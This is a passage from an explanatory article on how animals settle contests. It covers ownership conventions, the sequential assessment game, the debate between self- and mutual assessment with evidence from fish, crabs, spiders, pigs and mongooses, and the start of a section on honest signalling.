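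Looking only at fights can also hide a convention of respecting ownership. A study of a cichlid fish excluded the 95% of encounters in which the intruder retreated without fighting, though some of those intruders may have been passing through with no intention of challenging the owner. In *Goniozus* wasps, Bentley and colleagues looked at attacks as well as outcomes and found only weak respect for ownership.

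### When an intruder should ignore the rule

To follow an ownership convention, an animal needs to know only whether it is the owner or the intruder, not how strong its rival is. It can still mistake its role, as did the males that Davies slipped into occupied sunspots. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt, 2014) notes that the classical model assumes animals can always recognize the two roles.

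A weakness of this simple rule is that it treats strong and weak intruders alike. By Parker's break-even calculation, an intruder facing an owner that will fight back needs a 71% chance of winning when the prize's value, V, is 4 and C is 10. If V is only 1, the intruder needs a 91% chance, so few intruders would gain by breaking the convention. If V is 20, an intruder can gain by attacking even when it will probably lose.

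Among equally matched animals, the convention fails when the value of the prize (V) exceeds the harm from an injury (C). If V = 20 and C = 10, a Hawk among Bourgeois animals averages 20 as an owner and 5 as an intruder, or 12.5 overall. Bourgeois animals average only 10 against each other, so Hawks spread. A lack of other options has a similar effect. In the model that American Scientist describes, animals that are unlikely to survive long enough to find an empty site do better by fighting for an occupied one, despite the risk of injury.

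When an injury does more harm than the prize does good, an intruder that ignores the rule gains only if it can judge which owners it can beat and attacks only those. One that attacks every owner does no better than the mutant Hawk, whose expected payoff is −3 against an owner as strong as itself.

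## How can a contest reveal who is stronger before anyone is badly hurt?

An intruder that attacks only the owners it can beat must be able to identify them, and looking from a distance may not be enough. In 1974 Parker suggested that rivals find out who is stronger during the contest itself. According to Leimar and McNamara, he argued that harmless exchanges such as pushing with antlers evolve into tests of fighting ability. Parker did not specify how an animal would decide to leave based on a series of pushes.

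In 1983, Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar proposed the sequential assessment game, a model in which rivals estimate their relative strength through repeated exchanges. Each exchange gives both rivals a little information, with some error, and repetition reduces the error. This is a form of mutual assessment, in which an animal decides when to give up by comparing its own fighting ability with its opponent's.

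### How the game works

Daigle (2001), in *Assessment of Swimming Performance, Body Size and Aggression in a Dwarf Cichlid*, describes the game step by step. When two strangers meet, and neither has fought before, each starts by treating the other as its equal. They then repeat some action, such as a push or a display. Each repetition gives each animal a sample of the difference between its own fighting ability and its opponent's, with some random error. Each animal averages its samples so far and either stays for another exchange or leaves. The loser therefore decides when the contest ends, although a rival that is ahead may force the decision by escalating.

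Averaging helps because the errors tend to cancel out. If each exchange gives one sample, and the error in a sample has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n samples has a standard error of σ/√n. Suppose σ = 1 and an animal's opponent is stronger by 1. After four exchanges the standard error is 0.5, and the animal's average will typically be near −1. An average two standard errors below zero is fairly clear evidence that the animal is weaker. If the opponent is stronger by only 0.3, equally clear evidence requires a standard error of 0.15, which takes about 44 exchanges. The number needed is 4σ²/θ², where θ is the true difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of exchanges.

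An animal that always waited for such clear evidence might lose more by waiting than the prize is worth. In the game, it leaves when its average falls below a threshold called the switching line. After one exchange the line is far below zero, because a single sample can easily mislead, and it climbs towards zero as samples accumulate. In Daigle's example contest, one rival's average fluctuates above the line for most of 24 exchanges before dropping below it.

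Natural selection sets the line's position. An animal that leaves too readily gives up prizes it could have won, and one that stays too long uses energy and risks injury for nothing. A more valuable prize lowers the line, so animals persist despite less favourable estimates, while exchanges that take more energy or carry more risk raise it. Parker and Rubenstein had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. They found that selection favours short contests when the energy used and the risk of injury are high relative to the prize's value, when animals learn a lot about fighting ability from each round, and when the rivals are very unequal.

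Badly matched rivals can do much better in this game than in the war of attrition, where the two together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. The weaker one leaves after a few exchanges, so both avoid spending more. Well-matched rivals save much less. According to Daigle, an animal in this game spends more against an equal than against a stronger opponent, because it needs longer to find out which of them is stronger.

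### Why a bigger prize leads to a longer fight

*The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* (Franz, van der Post and colleagues, 2011) uses a simpler version that replaces the average with a running total, d, which starts each fight at 0. In every round, the animal estimates its own strength minus its opponent's, with an error of standard deviation 1, and subtracts this estimate from d. So d rises when the animal seems weaker than its opponent and falls when it seems stronger. The animal gives up when d rises above a threshold, T.

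A fixed T has much the same effect as the moving line. After n rounds, d is n times the average amount by which the animal has seemed weaker, so the animal leaves when that average exceeds T/n. With T = 3, the average must exceed 3 after one round but only 0.3 after ten. An internal state that rises and falls with each exchange is enough for the animal to follow this rule without doing arithmetic.

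Franz and colleagues show two sample fights with T = 3. The weaker rival gave up after 3 rounds when the two differed in strength by 1, and after 13 rounds when they differed by 0.3.

A higher threshold makes fights longer, but it also makes the stronger rival more likely to win. The weaker rival's total rises each round by only the true difference in strength, θ, on average. If θ is 0.3, the weaker rival needs an average of at least 5 rounds to reach a threshold of 1.5 and at least 10 to reach a threshold of 3. The stronger rival's total tends to fall, so that rival gives up only if a run of misleading samples raises its total to the threshold, T. For a random walk of this kind, the chance of that is at most e^(−2θT), which is 41% for a threshold of 1.5 and 17% for a threshold of 3.

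Both animals also lose something in each of those rounds. In the model, the loss is e^(opponent's strength − own strength). With a difference of 0.3, the weaker rival loses 1.35 per round and the stronger one 0.74. Whether the added accuracy is worth this loss depends on the prize.

Franz and colleagues let the threshold evolve for 5,000 generations in 1,000 groups of ten animals. Every pair in a group met ten times, and the prize was worth between 1 and 10. Among animals that fought to establish dominance, more valuable prizes led to higher thresholds, longer fights, and hierarchies that followed strength more closely.

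When the prize was worth 4 or less, turn-taking could also evolve, with two animals alternately getting the prize. A brief fight when they first met was enough to start the alternation. Their thresholds stayed very low whatever the prize was worth, since knowing who was stronger would have gained them nothing. Franz and colleagues knew of no evidence that animals in nature share a prize in this way. Even so, the result shows that assessment has drawbacks, and that rivals who could judge each other well may do better without it.

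### Why contests pass through phases

Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and then may lock antlers. In many species, contests likewise begin with behaviour that takes little effort or risk and gives rough information, then move on to more tiring or dangerous behaviour that gives better information.

A made-up example shows why this order can save effort. Suppose that one display costs 1 and gives a sample with an error of 2, while one bout of wrestling costs 10 and gives a sample with an error of 0.5. To get an estimate two standard errors away from zero, a rival would need:

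| True difference in strength | By display alone | By wrestling alone |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 1 display, cost 1 | 1 bout, cost 10 |
| **0.5** | 64 displays, cost 64 | 4 bouts, cost 40 |

Displaying is a more efficient way than wrestling to detect a large difference in strength, but wrestling is more efficient when the difference is small. Rivals that have just met don't know how large the difference is. If they display first, a badly matched pair can settle the contest by expending 1 unit, and only pairs that still can't tell who is stronger after a few displays go on to wrestle.

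Another possibility is that each phase reveals a different part of fighting ability. Daigle tested this on males of *Nannacara anomala*, a dwarf cichlid fish. Rivals first show each other their sides, then beat their tails to push water at each other, and finally lock mouths and wrestle. Daigle weighed the males, timed how quickly they responded to an aggressive rival, and measured their stamina and top speed in a tank with a current.

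Winners were heavier than losers in fights that ended during tail beating (p = 0.003) and faster than losers in fights that ended during mouth wrestling (p = 0.008). Daigle concluded that the fish assess size early and swimming performance later. However, if size settles many contests early, the fish that go on to wrestle will be similar in size, so something else must determine which one wins. A fast fish may also have the power to win at wrestling, whether or not its opponent is judging its speed.

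According to Leimar and McNamara, game theory has not conclusively explained when and why contests divide into clear phases, and contests in some species have no clear phases.

### What the game predicts

The game and its later extensions, which cover cases such as contests between owners and intruders, make several predictions that researchers can check by watching contests:

- Contests are shorter when the rivals are more unequal in fighting ability.
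- Closely matched rivals are more likely to reach the costly or dangerous phases.
- The phases come in a fixed order, and the rivals repeat each behaviour at a constant rate within a phase.
- The rivals' relative strength affects how many phases they go through, but not how long they spend in a phase that leads on to the next.
- The weaker rival sometimes wins because the stronger one misjudges and leaves. This happens more often when the two are closely matched.
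- Owners win more often than intruders, and the longest contests are those in which the intruder is slightly stronger.

Almost any theory of fighting would predict short contests between unequal rivals. The prediction about the length of completed phases is less obvious, which makes it a more demanding test.

### Cichlid fish

The first tests used the fish *Nannacara anomala*. In *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala* (1986), Enquist and Jakobsson paired fish that differed markedly in weight. Fights between fish more closely matched in weight lasted longer and were more likely to escalate from tail beating to mouth wrestling. Weight predicted the winner very well. Yet fish less than half their opponents' weight still fought, which suggested to Enquist and Jakobsson that sight alone gives a fish only limited information about its relative fighting ability.

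In 1990 Enquist, Leimar and others extended the game to contests with several harmless behaviours and compared it with fights between males of the same species. Leimar and McNamara describe this application as tentative and the agreement as qualitative. The fights did divide into phases, beginning with undemanding, uninformative displays and moving on to more demanding and more informative behaviour in long contests between fish of similar fighting ability.

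Koops and Grant (1993), in *Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests*, tested a much wider range of pairings, in which the larger fish weighed from 1.02 to 4.86 times as much as its opponent. The fish went through lateral display, biting, mouth wrestling and circling in a consistent order. Contests were shorter when the weights were more unequal, but the length of a completed phase did not depend on the weight ratio, so the less obvious prediction also held.

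The contests did not fit the model completely. Different behaviours overlapped in time, whereas in the model each phase ends before the next begins. The length of contests also varied in ways that the model does not explain. Koops and Grant still judged the structure of the contests consistent with the logic of the game.

In another cichlid, *Tilapia zillii*, Neat (1996), in *Behavioural and physiological studies of fighting in male Tilapia Zillii (Cichlidae)*, found that relative gonad weight predicted the winner much better than body size did, perhaps because a territory is worth more to a male who is readier to breed. The fish seemed to assess relative size when they wrestled with their mouths, but the smaller fish bit more, especially if it went on to win. So learning that an opponent is larger does not always persuade a motivated fish to leave.

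### Spiders and the value of the prize

The game also predicts that rivals will persist longer for a more valuable prize. This is hard to test because researchers can seldom measure what a prize is worth. The bowl and doily spider is an exception. Austad notes in *Competitive Mate Foraging in the Bowl and Doily Spider (Frontinella pyramitela)* that males rarely if ever eat, so females' eggs are the only important resource they compete for.

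Austad mated females with both normal males and males sterilized with X-rays, and found that the first male to mate fertilizes essentially all of a female's eggs, even if another male replaces him immediately after copulation. An unmated female is therefore a valuable resource, but a newcomer gains almost nothing by winning a female that has just mated. Austad measured and manipulated this resource to test a game-theory model of combat.

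According to Leimar and McNamara, a version of the sequential assessment game that allows for dangerous fighting later fitted data on these spiders' contests, including whether they ended in a lethal injury or in one male giving up. Females' webs are hard to find, which makes winning one more valuable and helps to explain why males risk death. Because the researchers chose the model's parameters to match the data, the fit is weaker support for the model than a correct prediction made in advance.

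In a field experiment on another spider, described in *Contests over Prey by Group-Living Pholcids (Holocnemus pluchei)*, Jakob (1994) used fruit flies, house flies and damselflies as prizes of increasing value. Fights over larger prey were more common but, contrary to the prediction, no more intense. They may have been more common simply because larger prey took longer to subdue, which gave other spiders more time to arrive and start a fight. Fights were most intense between spiders of the same size, which fits the prediction about strength.

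### Crabs and lizards

The effect of being evenly matched can be hard to separate from the effect of being large, as a study of crabs shows. In *Size-Dependent Agonistic Interaction Patterns in Juvenile Male Swimming Crabs (Portunus trituberculatus)*, Viateur, Wan and colleagues (2026) put four young males of about 70, 45, 25 and 15 grams in each of 12 tanks and filmed them for two hours in the evening. Fights were generally longer and more intense between crabs closer in size. The most uneven pairing, 70 against 15 grams, had the most encounters in which one crab submitted without physical contact.

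Moderate and strong fights were most frequent between the 70-gram and 45-gram crabs. This pair was the closest in size by ratio, at about 1.6 to 1, but the two smallest crabs were almost as close, at about 1.7 to 1, and differed by fewer grams. If only similarity in size mattered, the two smallest crabs should have fought about as hard. Viateur and colleagues suggest that larger bodies and stronger claws also promote escalation. They classed a fight as strong when the loser repeatedly retreated and then started again, whereas in the sequential assessment game a rival that leaves does not come back. They designed the study to test the effects of fighting ability in general, not to test this game.

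Male green anole lizards seem to follow the order of phases but escalate when, according to the game, they should not. Jenssen, DeCourcy and Congdon (2005), in *Assessment in contests of male lizards (Anolis carolinensis)*, staged ten contests between males of nearly equal size and ten between mismatched males. Every male had a female and had settled into his half of the enclosure before the experimenters removed the partition. Jenssen and colleagues concluded that a game with fixed phases best described the contests. However, they defined the phases by the distance between the males, which accounts for part of the order, since two lizards that start about two metres apart must pass through the middle distances before they can touch.

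The larger male won eight of the ten mismatched contests, the smaller male won one, and one was a stalemate. The smaller males had good reason to keep their distance, but they invaded their opponents' territory, displayed aggressively and fought. Jenssen and colleagues see this as support for a game-theory model called the "Napoleon complex", in which smaller males start fights they usually lose. Each male may also have had so much to lose that even a slim chance of winning was worth a fight. The closely matched pairs fit the game poorly too. They differed in length by an average of only half a millimetre, so misjudgements should have been common, yet a smaller male won only once.

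Fiddler crabs offer some of the most detailed evidence and some of the most awkward. For *Residency and size affect fight duration and outcome in the fiddler crab*, Jennions and Backwell (1996) took 82 males from their burrows on a South African mudflat, released them a few metres away, and recorded the first serious fight each one started with a burrow owner. Owners won 57 of the 82 fights. The intruder had the larger claw in 22 of the 25 fights he won. Fights averaged 47 seconds when the winner was larger and 88 seconds when he was smaller, as the game predicts.

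The link between size difference and duration was much weaker. It was not statistically significant across all the fights with a recorded duration, and became significant only when Jennions and Backwell left out four fights between very unequal males. Even then, the size difference accounted for only about 6% of the variation in duration. Smaller crabs also did not win steadily more often as the rivals became closer in size. They won 41% of fights in the most unequal fifth of the pairs, 25–38% in the next three fifths and 65% in the most equal fifth.

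The fights also began with pushing and interlocked claws, which seem demanding, and did not clearly build up from anything less demanding. Jennions and Backwell suggest that the crabs may judge each other by sight beforehand and then fight as hard as they can. The released males did tend to pick owners slightly smaller than themselves.

All-out fights without any assessment would produce many of the same patterns. Jennions and Backwell give the example of two boxers who come out swinging without assessing each other. The bout will still tend to be short if one is much better, and a lucky punch is more likely to decide it if they are closely matched. A short contest between unequal rivals therefore doesn't prove that either one judged the other. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (Massote, Palaoro and colleagues, 2025) describes another rule that researchers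 often find support for, in which each animal stays until its own costs reach a limit.

*Modeling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* (2022) attributes much of the gap between theory and experiment to relying on how contests end. The sequential assessment game describes how an animal's estimate changes from one exchange to the next, but most tests of it recorded only who won, how long the contest took and how far it escalated. The paper proposes tracking the rivals' movements to work out how each responds to the other, and whether that response changes with their fighting abilities as the contest goes on.

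## Do animals assess their opponents or only themselves?

An animal using self-assessment decides when to give up based only on its own state and accumulated costs, staying until those costs reach a limit. A weak animal soon reaches its limit, so its contests are short whoever it faces. Self-assessment avoids less harm than mutual assessment because an outmatched animal still continues until it reaches its limit.

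### Two versions of self-assessment

In 1996, Payne and Pagel proposed the energetic war of attrition, which adds differences in fighting ability to the war of attrition. Briffa and Elwood (2009) explain in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests* that animals in this model can differ both in how much energy they will spend before giving up and in how fast they spend it. In the model, an animal is worn down only by its own efforts.

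In Payne's cumulative assessment model of 1998, an opponent can add to an animal's costs, for example by injuring it. Suppose an animal gives up once its costs reach 60, and its own efforts add 2 a minute. It lasts 30 minutes against an opponent that does it no harm, 20 minutes against one that adds a further 1 a minute, and 10 minutes against one that adds 4 a minute. A stronger opponent therefore wins sooner, although the loser responds only to its own costs.

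Under cumulative assessment, a bite brings the loser closer to its limit. Under mutual assessment, the loser also learns about its opponent from the bite, so a single hard bite may make it leave long before it is exhausted.

### Why the difference in size is misleading

*The mismeasure of animal contests* (Taylor and Elwood, 2003) showed that contests can be shorter when rivals differ more in size even if each animal assesses only itself. For years, biologists had used this pattern to test for mutual assessment. In Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood write that researchers found it in virtually every species they studied, and so came to see mutual assessment as a basic ability of all animals.

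Suppose, for example, that the sizes of two rivals are drawn at random from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and that the contest lasts as long as the smaller animal can endure, which is proportional to its size. Neither rival assesses the other. Two animals can differ by 0.8 only if the smaller one is below 0.2, so a large difference always comes with a small loser and a short contest.

The correlation between duration and size difference is exactly −0.5. The smaller size, S, and the larger, L, each have a variance of 1/18, and their covariance is 1/36. The difference, L − S, also has a variance of 1/18. Its covariance with S is 1/36 − 1/18, or −1/36, and dividing this by 1/18 gives −0.5. Many researchers would have taken a correlation this strong as good evidence of mutual assessment.

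Taylor and Elwood examined how contest duration relates to the loser's size and the winner's size separately. Contests should last longer when the loser is larger, whether animals assess each other or only themselves. Under mutual assessment, a larger winner should shorten the contest, because the loser can more easily tell that it is outmatched. If each animal responds only to its own efforts, the winner's size should have little effect.

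In the example, duration has a correlation of 1 with the loser's size and 0.5 with the winner's. The second correlation is positive only because a loser can be any size below the winner's, so larger winners have larger losers on average. If duration instead fell steadily as the size difference grew, the correlations would be 0.5 for the loser and −0.5 for the winner.

This test changed the interpretation of some well-known contests. Male stalk-eyed flies have eyes at the ends of long stalks, and an early study concluded that rivals compare their stalks. According to Scientific American, a reanalysis of the same data found that how long a contest lasted depended on the loser's size but not the winner's.

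Male *Metellina mengei* spiders fighting over a female stop grappling and stretch out their long front legs towards each other, which looks like a way of comparing size. *Imperfect assessment and limited information preclude optimal strategies in male-male fights* (Bridge, Elwood and Dick, 2000) describes field experiments on males competing for access to females' webs. Winners were significantly larger than losers, especially in the length of their first pair of legs. Yet Scientific American reports that the winner's size had no bearing on how long contests lasted, so stretching out the legs did not seem to help the smaller male decide to leave.

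Elwood and his colleagues had found the same pattern in 1990 in amphipods, small shrimp-like animals whose males try to pull females away from rival males. Heavier losers held out longer, but the winner's weight had no detectable effect. Other biologists largely dismissed this as an oddity until similar results from spiders prompted Taylor and Elwood to look for a fault in the usual test.

### When injuries look like assessment

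Researchers can use Taylor and Elwood's remedy to identify contests in which the winner's strength makes no difference, but not to determine why a stronger winner ends a contest sooner. Briffa and Elwood pointed out that inflicted costs can mimic mutual assessment. In the numerical example of the cumulative model, duration falls from 20 minutes to 10 as the opponent becomes more damaging, and a loser with a higher limit lasts longer. Researchers had begun to treat both relationships as signs of mutual assessment.

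Studies of shore crabs, house crickets, jumping spiders and killifish had all found both relationships. Briffa and Elwood doubted that these species relied purely on mutual assessment, because other details of their contests did not fit. They recommended looking at how a contest develops as well as how long it lasts. The self-assessment models allow intensity to rise or fall within a phase, but the sequential assessment game predicts that it stays constant. Fallow deer, for example, clash head-on less often as a fight goes on, which fits self-assessment but not mutual assessment.

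Another test uses rivals of equal size and compares small pairs with large ones. If animals compare themselves with each other, every such pair faces the same difficulty, so contests should last about as long whatever the rivals' size. If each animal has its own limit, large pairs should last longer. The main predictions are:

| | Energetic war of attrition | Cumulative assessment | Mutual assessment |
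|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivals more unequal** | shorter | shorter | shorter |
| **Loser stronger** | longer | longer | longer |
| **Winner stronger** | little change, or slightly longer | shorter | shorter |
| **Equal rivals, both stronger** | longer | longer | no change |
| **Intensity within a phase** | can rise or fall | can rise or fall | constant |

The test with equal rivals can also fail to separate cumulative from mutual assessment, because large animals can endure more but they can do more harm too. Suppose each small rival gives up when effort and injury total 60 units, and each minute adds 2 from its own effort and 4 from its opponent's attacks. If large rivals have a limit of 120, and each minute adds 2 from effort and 10 from attacks, both contests last 10 minutes. Small and large pairs then fight for equally long under cumulative assessment, as they would under mutual assessment.

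This ambiguity affects one of the better cases for mutual assessment, the mantis shrimp *Neogonodactylus bredini*, which fights over territory with the same limbs it uses to strike hard-shelled prey. *The Behavior and Energetics of Ritualized Weapon Use in Mantis Shrimp (Stomatopoda)* (Green, 2018) reports that the size of the structures rivals displayed did not correlate with how well they could strike. Almost all contests involved high-force blows, though most blows landed on the opponent's armoured tailplate. Winners hit more often than losers, but not harder.

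Green and Patek (2018), in *Mutual assessment during ritualized fighting in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)*, combined several tests, using randomly matched rivals and rivals of equal length. The randomly matched contests ruled out pure self-assessment. Once the animals started exchanging blows, they rarely returned to milder behaviour, which also fits mutual assessment. The equal-length contests ruled out cumulative assessment under Arnott and Elwood's (2009) criteria, but not under Fawcett and Mowles's (2013). Blows to an armoured plate could well be a fairly safe way to show stamina, but they could also tire or hurt the animal that receives them, and the results do not fully separate these explanations.

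### Animals that change their rule

An animal may use one rule while displaying and another while fighting. Scientific American describes work by Yuying Hsu and colleagues on mangrove killifish, which compete for territory. During displays, a fish was more likely to back down if its opponent was larger. Rivals closer in size tended to go on to fight, and once a fight began, they appeared to learn nothing more about each other. In this species, mutual assessment prevents some fights, and self-assessment determines how long the others last.

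The two rivals in a contest can also follow different rules. When hermit crabs fight over shells, the attacker seems to learn little or nothing about the defender, but the defender responds to how the attacker fights. This makes sense because the defender has withdrawn into its shell while the attacker delivers the blows.

Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, asked whether animals have to learn mutual assessment. They tested 316 pigs in pairs at 10 weeks of age, before any of them had fought a stranger, and again at 13 weeks. Between the tests, they put just over half the pigs into new groups with several strangers. The resulting fights left these pigs with an average of 124 skin wounds, compared with 7 for the others.

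In the first contests, pigs seemed to assess only themselves. Contests were longer when the loser was heavier, and the winner's weight made no detectable difference. In the second contests, only the pigs that had not gone into new groups showed signs of mutual assessment, and only before fighting began. Their pre-fight phase was longer when the loser was heavier and shorter when the winner was heavier. Pigs with much more fighting experience again seemed to assess only themselves.

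Camerlink and colleagues had expected pigs to judge opponents better with more experience. They suggest that a single contest may teach a pig to gather information, whereas fighting several aggressive strangers may teach it that gathering information isn't worthwhile. The evidence for this is weak. They tested 30 relationships between a rival's weight and a measure of the contest. Six were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. The two results that point to mutual assessment had p-values of 0.02 and 0.03.

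About 39% of unequal pairs settled their first contest without fighting, compared with about 74% in the second, whether or not the pigs had been through the extra fights. But the pigs were also three weeks older by then, so experience may not be the only reason for the increase.

### What the meta-analyses found

A single species could be an exception, so two research teams pooled results from many species. Pinto and colleagues (2019), in *All by myself?*, found that contests lasted longer when losers had greater fighting ability, but found no consistent pattern for winners. When rivals were equally matched, contests also lasted longer between stronger pairs. Both results favour self-assessment. Results were similar for species that fought with physical contact and those that did not.

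Massote and colleagues then asked whether the danger of fighting explains which assessment rule a species uses. They expected mutual assessment in species that fight with weapons, because an animal that persisted to its limit in every contest it lost would accumulate serious injuries. Self-assessment would be less dangerous for species without weapons. They analyzed 80 effect sizes from 36 species, with 40 for losers and 40 for winners.

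They found nearly the opposite. In the 22 species that fight with weapons, contests were longer on average when losers were stronger, while winners' strength had no consistent effect. This fits self-assessment. Of the 14 species with less dangerous contests, five fitted self-assessment, five fitted mutual assessment and four fitted neither.

The two analyses are not independent evidence for self-assessment, because 72 of the 80 effect sizes came from the database that Pinto and colleagues compiled. The effects also vary a lot around the averages, mostly between individual samples. And the evidence for self-assessment depends partly on finding no relationship between the winner's strength and how long the contest lasts, which can easily happen in a small study that measures fighting ability poorly.

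The models are also a poor match for many of the species that seem to support them. The original war of attrition assumes that rivals display without touching each other, and Pinto and colleagues found that behaviour in most species conflicted with the assumptions of such models. A species can therefore show the correlations that a model predicts even though its contests work differently from the model.

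### Is duration a good measure of cost?

Most of these studies use a contest's duration as a proxy for the exertion and injury it involves, which works badly if rivals spend much of the time doing something harmless. In the pigs' first contests, total duration had a correlation of only 0.36 with the number of skin wounds and 0.20 with the rise in blood lactate, a sign of exertion. For time spent fighting, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.62.

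Pigs that had been through the extra fights had longer second contests than the others but did not have significantly more wounds. They spent the additional time in the phase before fighting, when pigs may be inspecting each other or exploring the pen. A researcher who looked only at duration would conclude that these contests were harder on the pigs.

Duration is also the same for both animals, even when one is hurt more than the other. Losing pigs had an average of 61 wounds and winners 32. This is a particular problem for testing cumulative assessment, in which the loser leaves because of what its opponent has done to it. Counting wounds avoids the problem. Time spent fighting is also the same for both animals, and it is missing for every pair that settles without a fight. Leaving those pairs out would exclude the contests in which assessment may have worked best.

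### Why ignore a stronger opponent?

Massote and colleagues offer several explanations for self-assessment in species with weapons. Animals may be unable to gather information while they are grappling or exchanging blows. This would fit the killifish and a tropical cricket whose males seem to switch from mutual to self-assessment once contact begins. An animal with large weapons may also be better at withstanding them. In fiddler crabs, males with stronger claws also have a tougher outer layer where rivals grip them, so how long the loser lasts could depend largely on its own build.

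Their preferred explanation is that dangerous weapons evolve where losers have little chance to breed elsewhere, as in some fig wasps, and so gain little by retreating from a stronger opponent. Male damselflies that lose a mating site can look for another or try to mate another way, and some damselfly species seem to assess their rivals. On this account, having so much to lose leads animals both to evolve dangerous weapons and to persist in fights, and the danger of the weapons does not itself determine whether they assess their opponents. Researchers have not yet tested this by comparing the lifetime breeding success of winners and losers across species.

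Brainpower may also affect which kind of assessment a species uses. Scientific American notes that sea anemones, which have only a simple network of nerves, appear to use self-assessment, while cuttlefish, which have refined senses, use mutual assessment. But two examples are weak evidence, and the simple running total in Franz and colleagues' model suggests that mutual assessment need not take much intelligence.

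Finding out about an opponent can also reveal something about oneself. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap (2014) modelled this in *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests*, using a version of the Hawk–Dove game in which each animal is either weak or strong. Animals know their own strength and how common weak animals are, but must make an effort to learn more about a particular opponent. The chance of misjudging the opponent falls exponentially with effort. If half the population is weak, an animal that makes no effort misjudges its opponent half the time. At an efficiency of 1, one unit of effort reduces this to 18%, and two units to 7%.

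In a tug of war, an animal that pulls to test its opponent's strength also reveals its own. This suits a strong animal, because a weak opponent that recognizes its strength will leave. A weak animal has more to lose, because its opponent may have mistaken it for a strong one and been about to retreat. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap conclude that weak animals face a trade-off between learning about opponents and hiding their own weakness. Both strong and weak animals must also choose between investing in assessment and simply persisting. An animal may therefore do better not to assess its rivals, even if it has the senses and intelligence to do so.

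### Contests between groups

Researchers have played recordings of strangers' calls to test whether animals can compare the number of animals in their own group with the number in a rival group. According to the Lion Recovery Fund, female lions are more likely to respond to another group's roars when they outnumber the callers, whereas males tend to approach regardless of how many lions are roaring. *Numerical assessment and individual call discrimination by wild spotted hyaenas, Crocuta crocuta* reports that hyenas became more vigilant when they heard several unfamiliar callers, and that they could distinguish between one, two and three callers.

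These experiments show that animals can estimate the size of a rival group, but not that this estimate determines when they give up a fight, because the animals heard a loudspeaker and had no rival to fight. Rayner, Green and colleagues (2025) studied real contests in *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests*, using records of 633 encounters between groups of banded mongooses in Uganda, collected over 21 years. Apart from Briffa's work on human wars, they knew of no earlier direct test of this kind in a social species.

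Banded mongooses have good reason to judge their opponents well. Fights between groups account for at least 10% of adult deaths and 20% of infant deaths with a known cause. Groups with more adult males are more likely to win. Rayner and colleagues therefore expected mutual assessment, in which a losing group would be less willing to fight when the winning group had many males.

In the 253 contests analysed, physical fighting was more likely when the losing group had more adult males. An increase of one standard deviation in their number raised the odds of fighting by about 68%. The number of males in the winning group had a weaker positive effect that was not statistically significant. Mutual assessment predicts that this effect should be negative, so the results favour self-assessment, although the range of uncertainty includes a small negative effect.

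The records did not include how long contests lasted, so Rayner and colleagues used physical fighting as their measure of cost. They usually could not tell which group had started a fight and assumed that both had taken part in the decision to fight. A losing group that wanted to leave may sometimes have been forced to fight. If so, whether a contest became physical would partly reflect the winners' decision.

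Rayner and colleagues suggest that a group has little time to assess its rivals when they meet, but has long experience of its own strength, partly through play-fighting. Alternatively, a few bold individuals may start fights and the rest follow, which would require no collective assessment. The researchers modelled this too and still found support for self-assessment.

The number of opponents may be a poor guide to a group's fighting ability. Green, Briffa and Cant, in *Assessment during Intergroup Contests*, point out that some members may leave the fighting to others, so a large group may have a small fighting force. The value of extra numbers also depends on how the group uses them. Under Lanchester's laws, which date from the First World War, the smaller side's rate of losses should rise in proportion to the numerical advantage if the larger side holds its extra members in reserve. If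 the larger side's members all attack at once, they can concentrate on outnumbered opponents, and the rate should rise with the square of that advantage. A threefold advantage could therefore have a threefold or a ninefold effect, and rivals could not tell which by counting each other before the fight.

### From one rule to a spectrum

Some animals may respond mainly to their opponents and hardly at all to their own strength. In *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment*, Green, Kelley and Caves (2025) put male green swordtail fish in a tank with a live female in the middle and an animated rival on a screen at each end. They showed 26 males seven pairs of rivals of different sizes. As the average size of the two rivals increased, males spent less time near the larger one and more time near the female.

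A statistical model based on the rivals' average size fitted this behaviour best. Models based only on the male's own size, or only on how he compared with the larger rival, did worse than a model that ignored size. However, none of the seven models used the larger rival's size alone, so the males may have been avoiding a large fish without averaging the rivals' sizes. The animated rivals also could not fight, and an earlier study of real one-on-one contests in this species supported mutual assessment.

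In *Further mismeasures of animal contests*, Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019) argue that researchers should stop assigning each species to a single rule. They describe a spectrum from self-assessment alone to opponent assessment alone, with mutual assessment at the midpoint. An individual's position on the spectrum can change with experience, with the opponent and even during a single contest, as in the killifish.

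The usual tests can easily misclassify an animal whose strategy lies between self-assessment and mutual assessment. If the loser in the earlier example of two sizes drawn at random gives its opponent's size half as much weight as its own, duration equals a constant plus S − L/2. Duration then has a correlation of 0.87 with the loser's size and exactly 0 with the winner's. The loser leaves sooner when its opponent is larger, but larger winners also tend to face larger losers, which persist longer, and the two effects cancel out.

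A researcher who looked at the two correlations separately would classify this animal as a pure self-assessor. An analysis that included both sizes at once would detect the opponent's influence. Rayner and colleagues used this kind of analysis for numbers of males. Massote and colleagues compared separate correlations for losers and winners, so some of the species that seem to assess only themselves may also assess their opponents to some extent.

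## What stops a weak animal from displaying as a strong one?

Animals judge a rival by what it displays, so a weak animal gains if it can pass for a strong one. If looking strong had no drawbacks, every animal would do it, and rivals would evolve to ignore the display. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, describes three kinds of signal that could stay honest anyway. An index signal cannot be faked because it depends physically on the quality it shows. A handicap signal is a greater burden on a weak signaller than on a strong one. Any animal could produce a conventional signal, but rivals keep it honest by how they respond to it.

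### Croaks and roars

The physics of sound production makes a large toad croak more deeply than a small one. Male toads compete by trying to push a rival off a female's back. In 1978 Nick Davies and Tim Halliday silenced males that were holding females and played recorded croaks to attackers. The attackers tried to take the female less often when the croaks were deep. They also attacked large males less than small ones when the croaks were the same, so they must have judged size in some other way too, perhaps by the strength of the defender's kicks.

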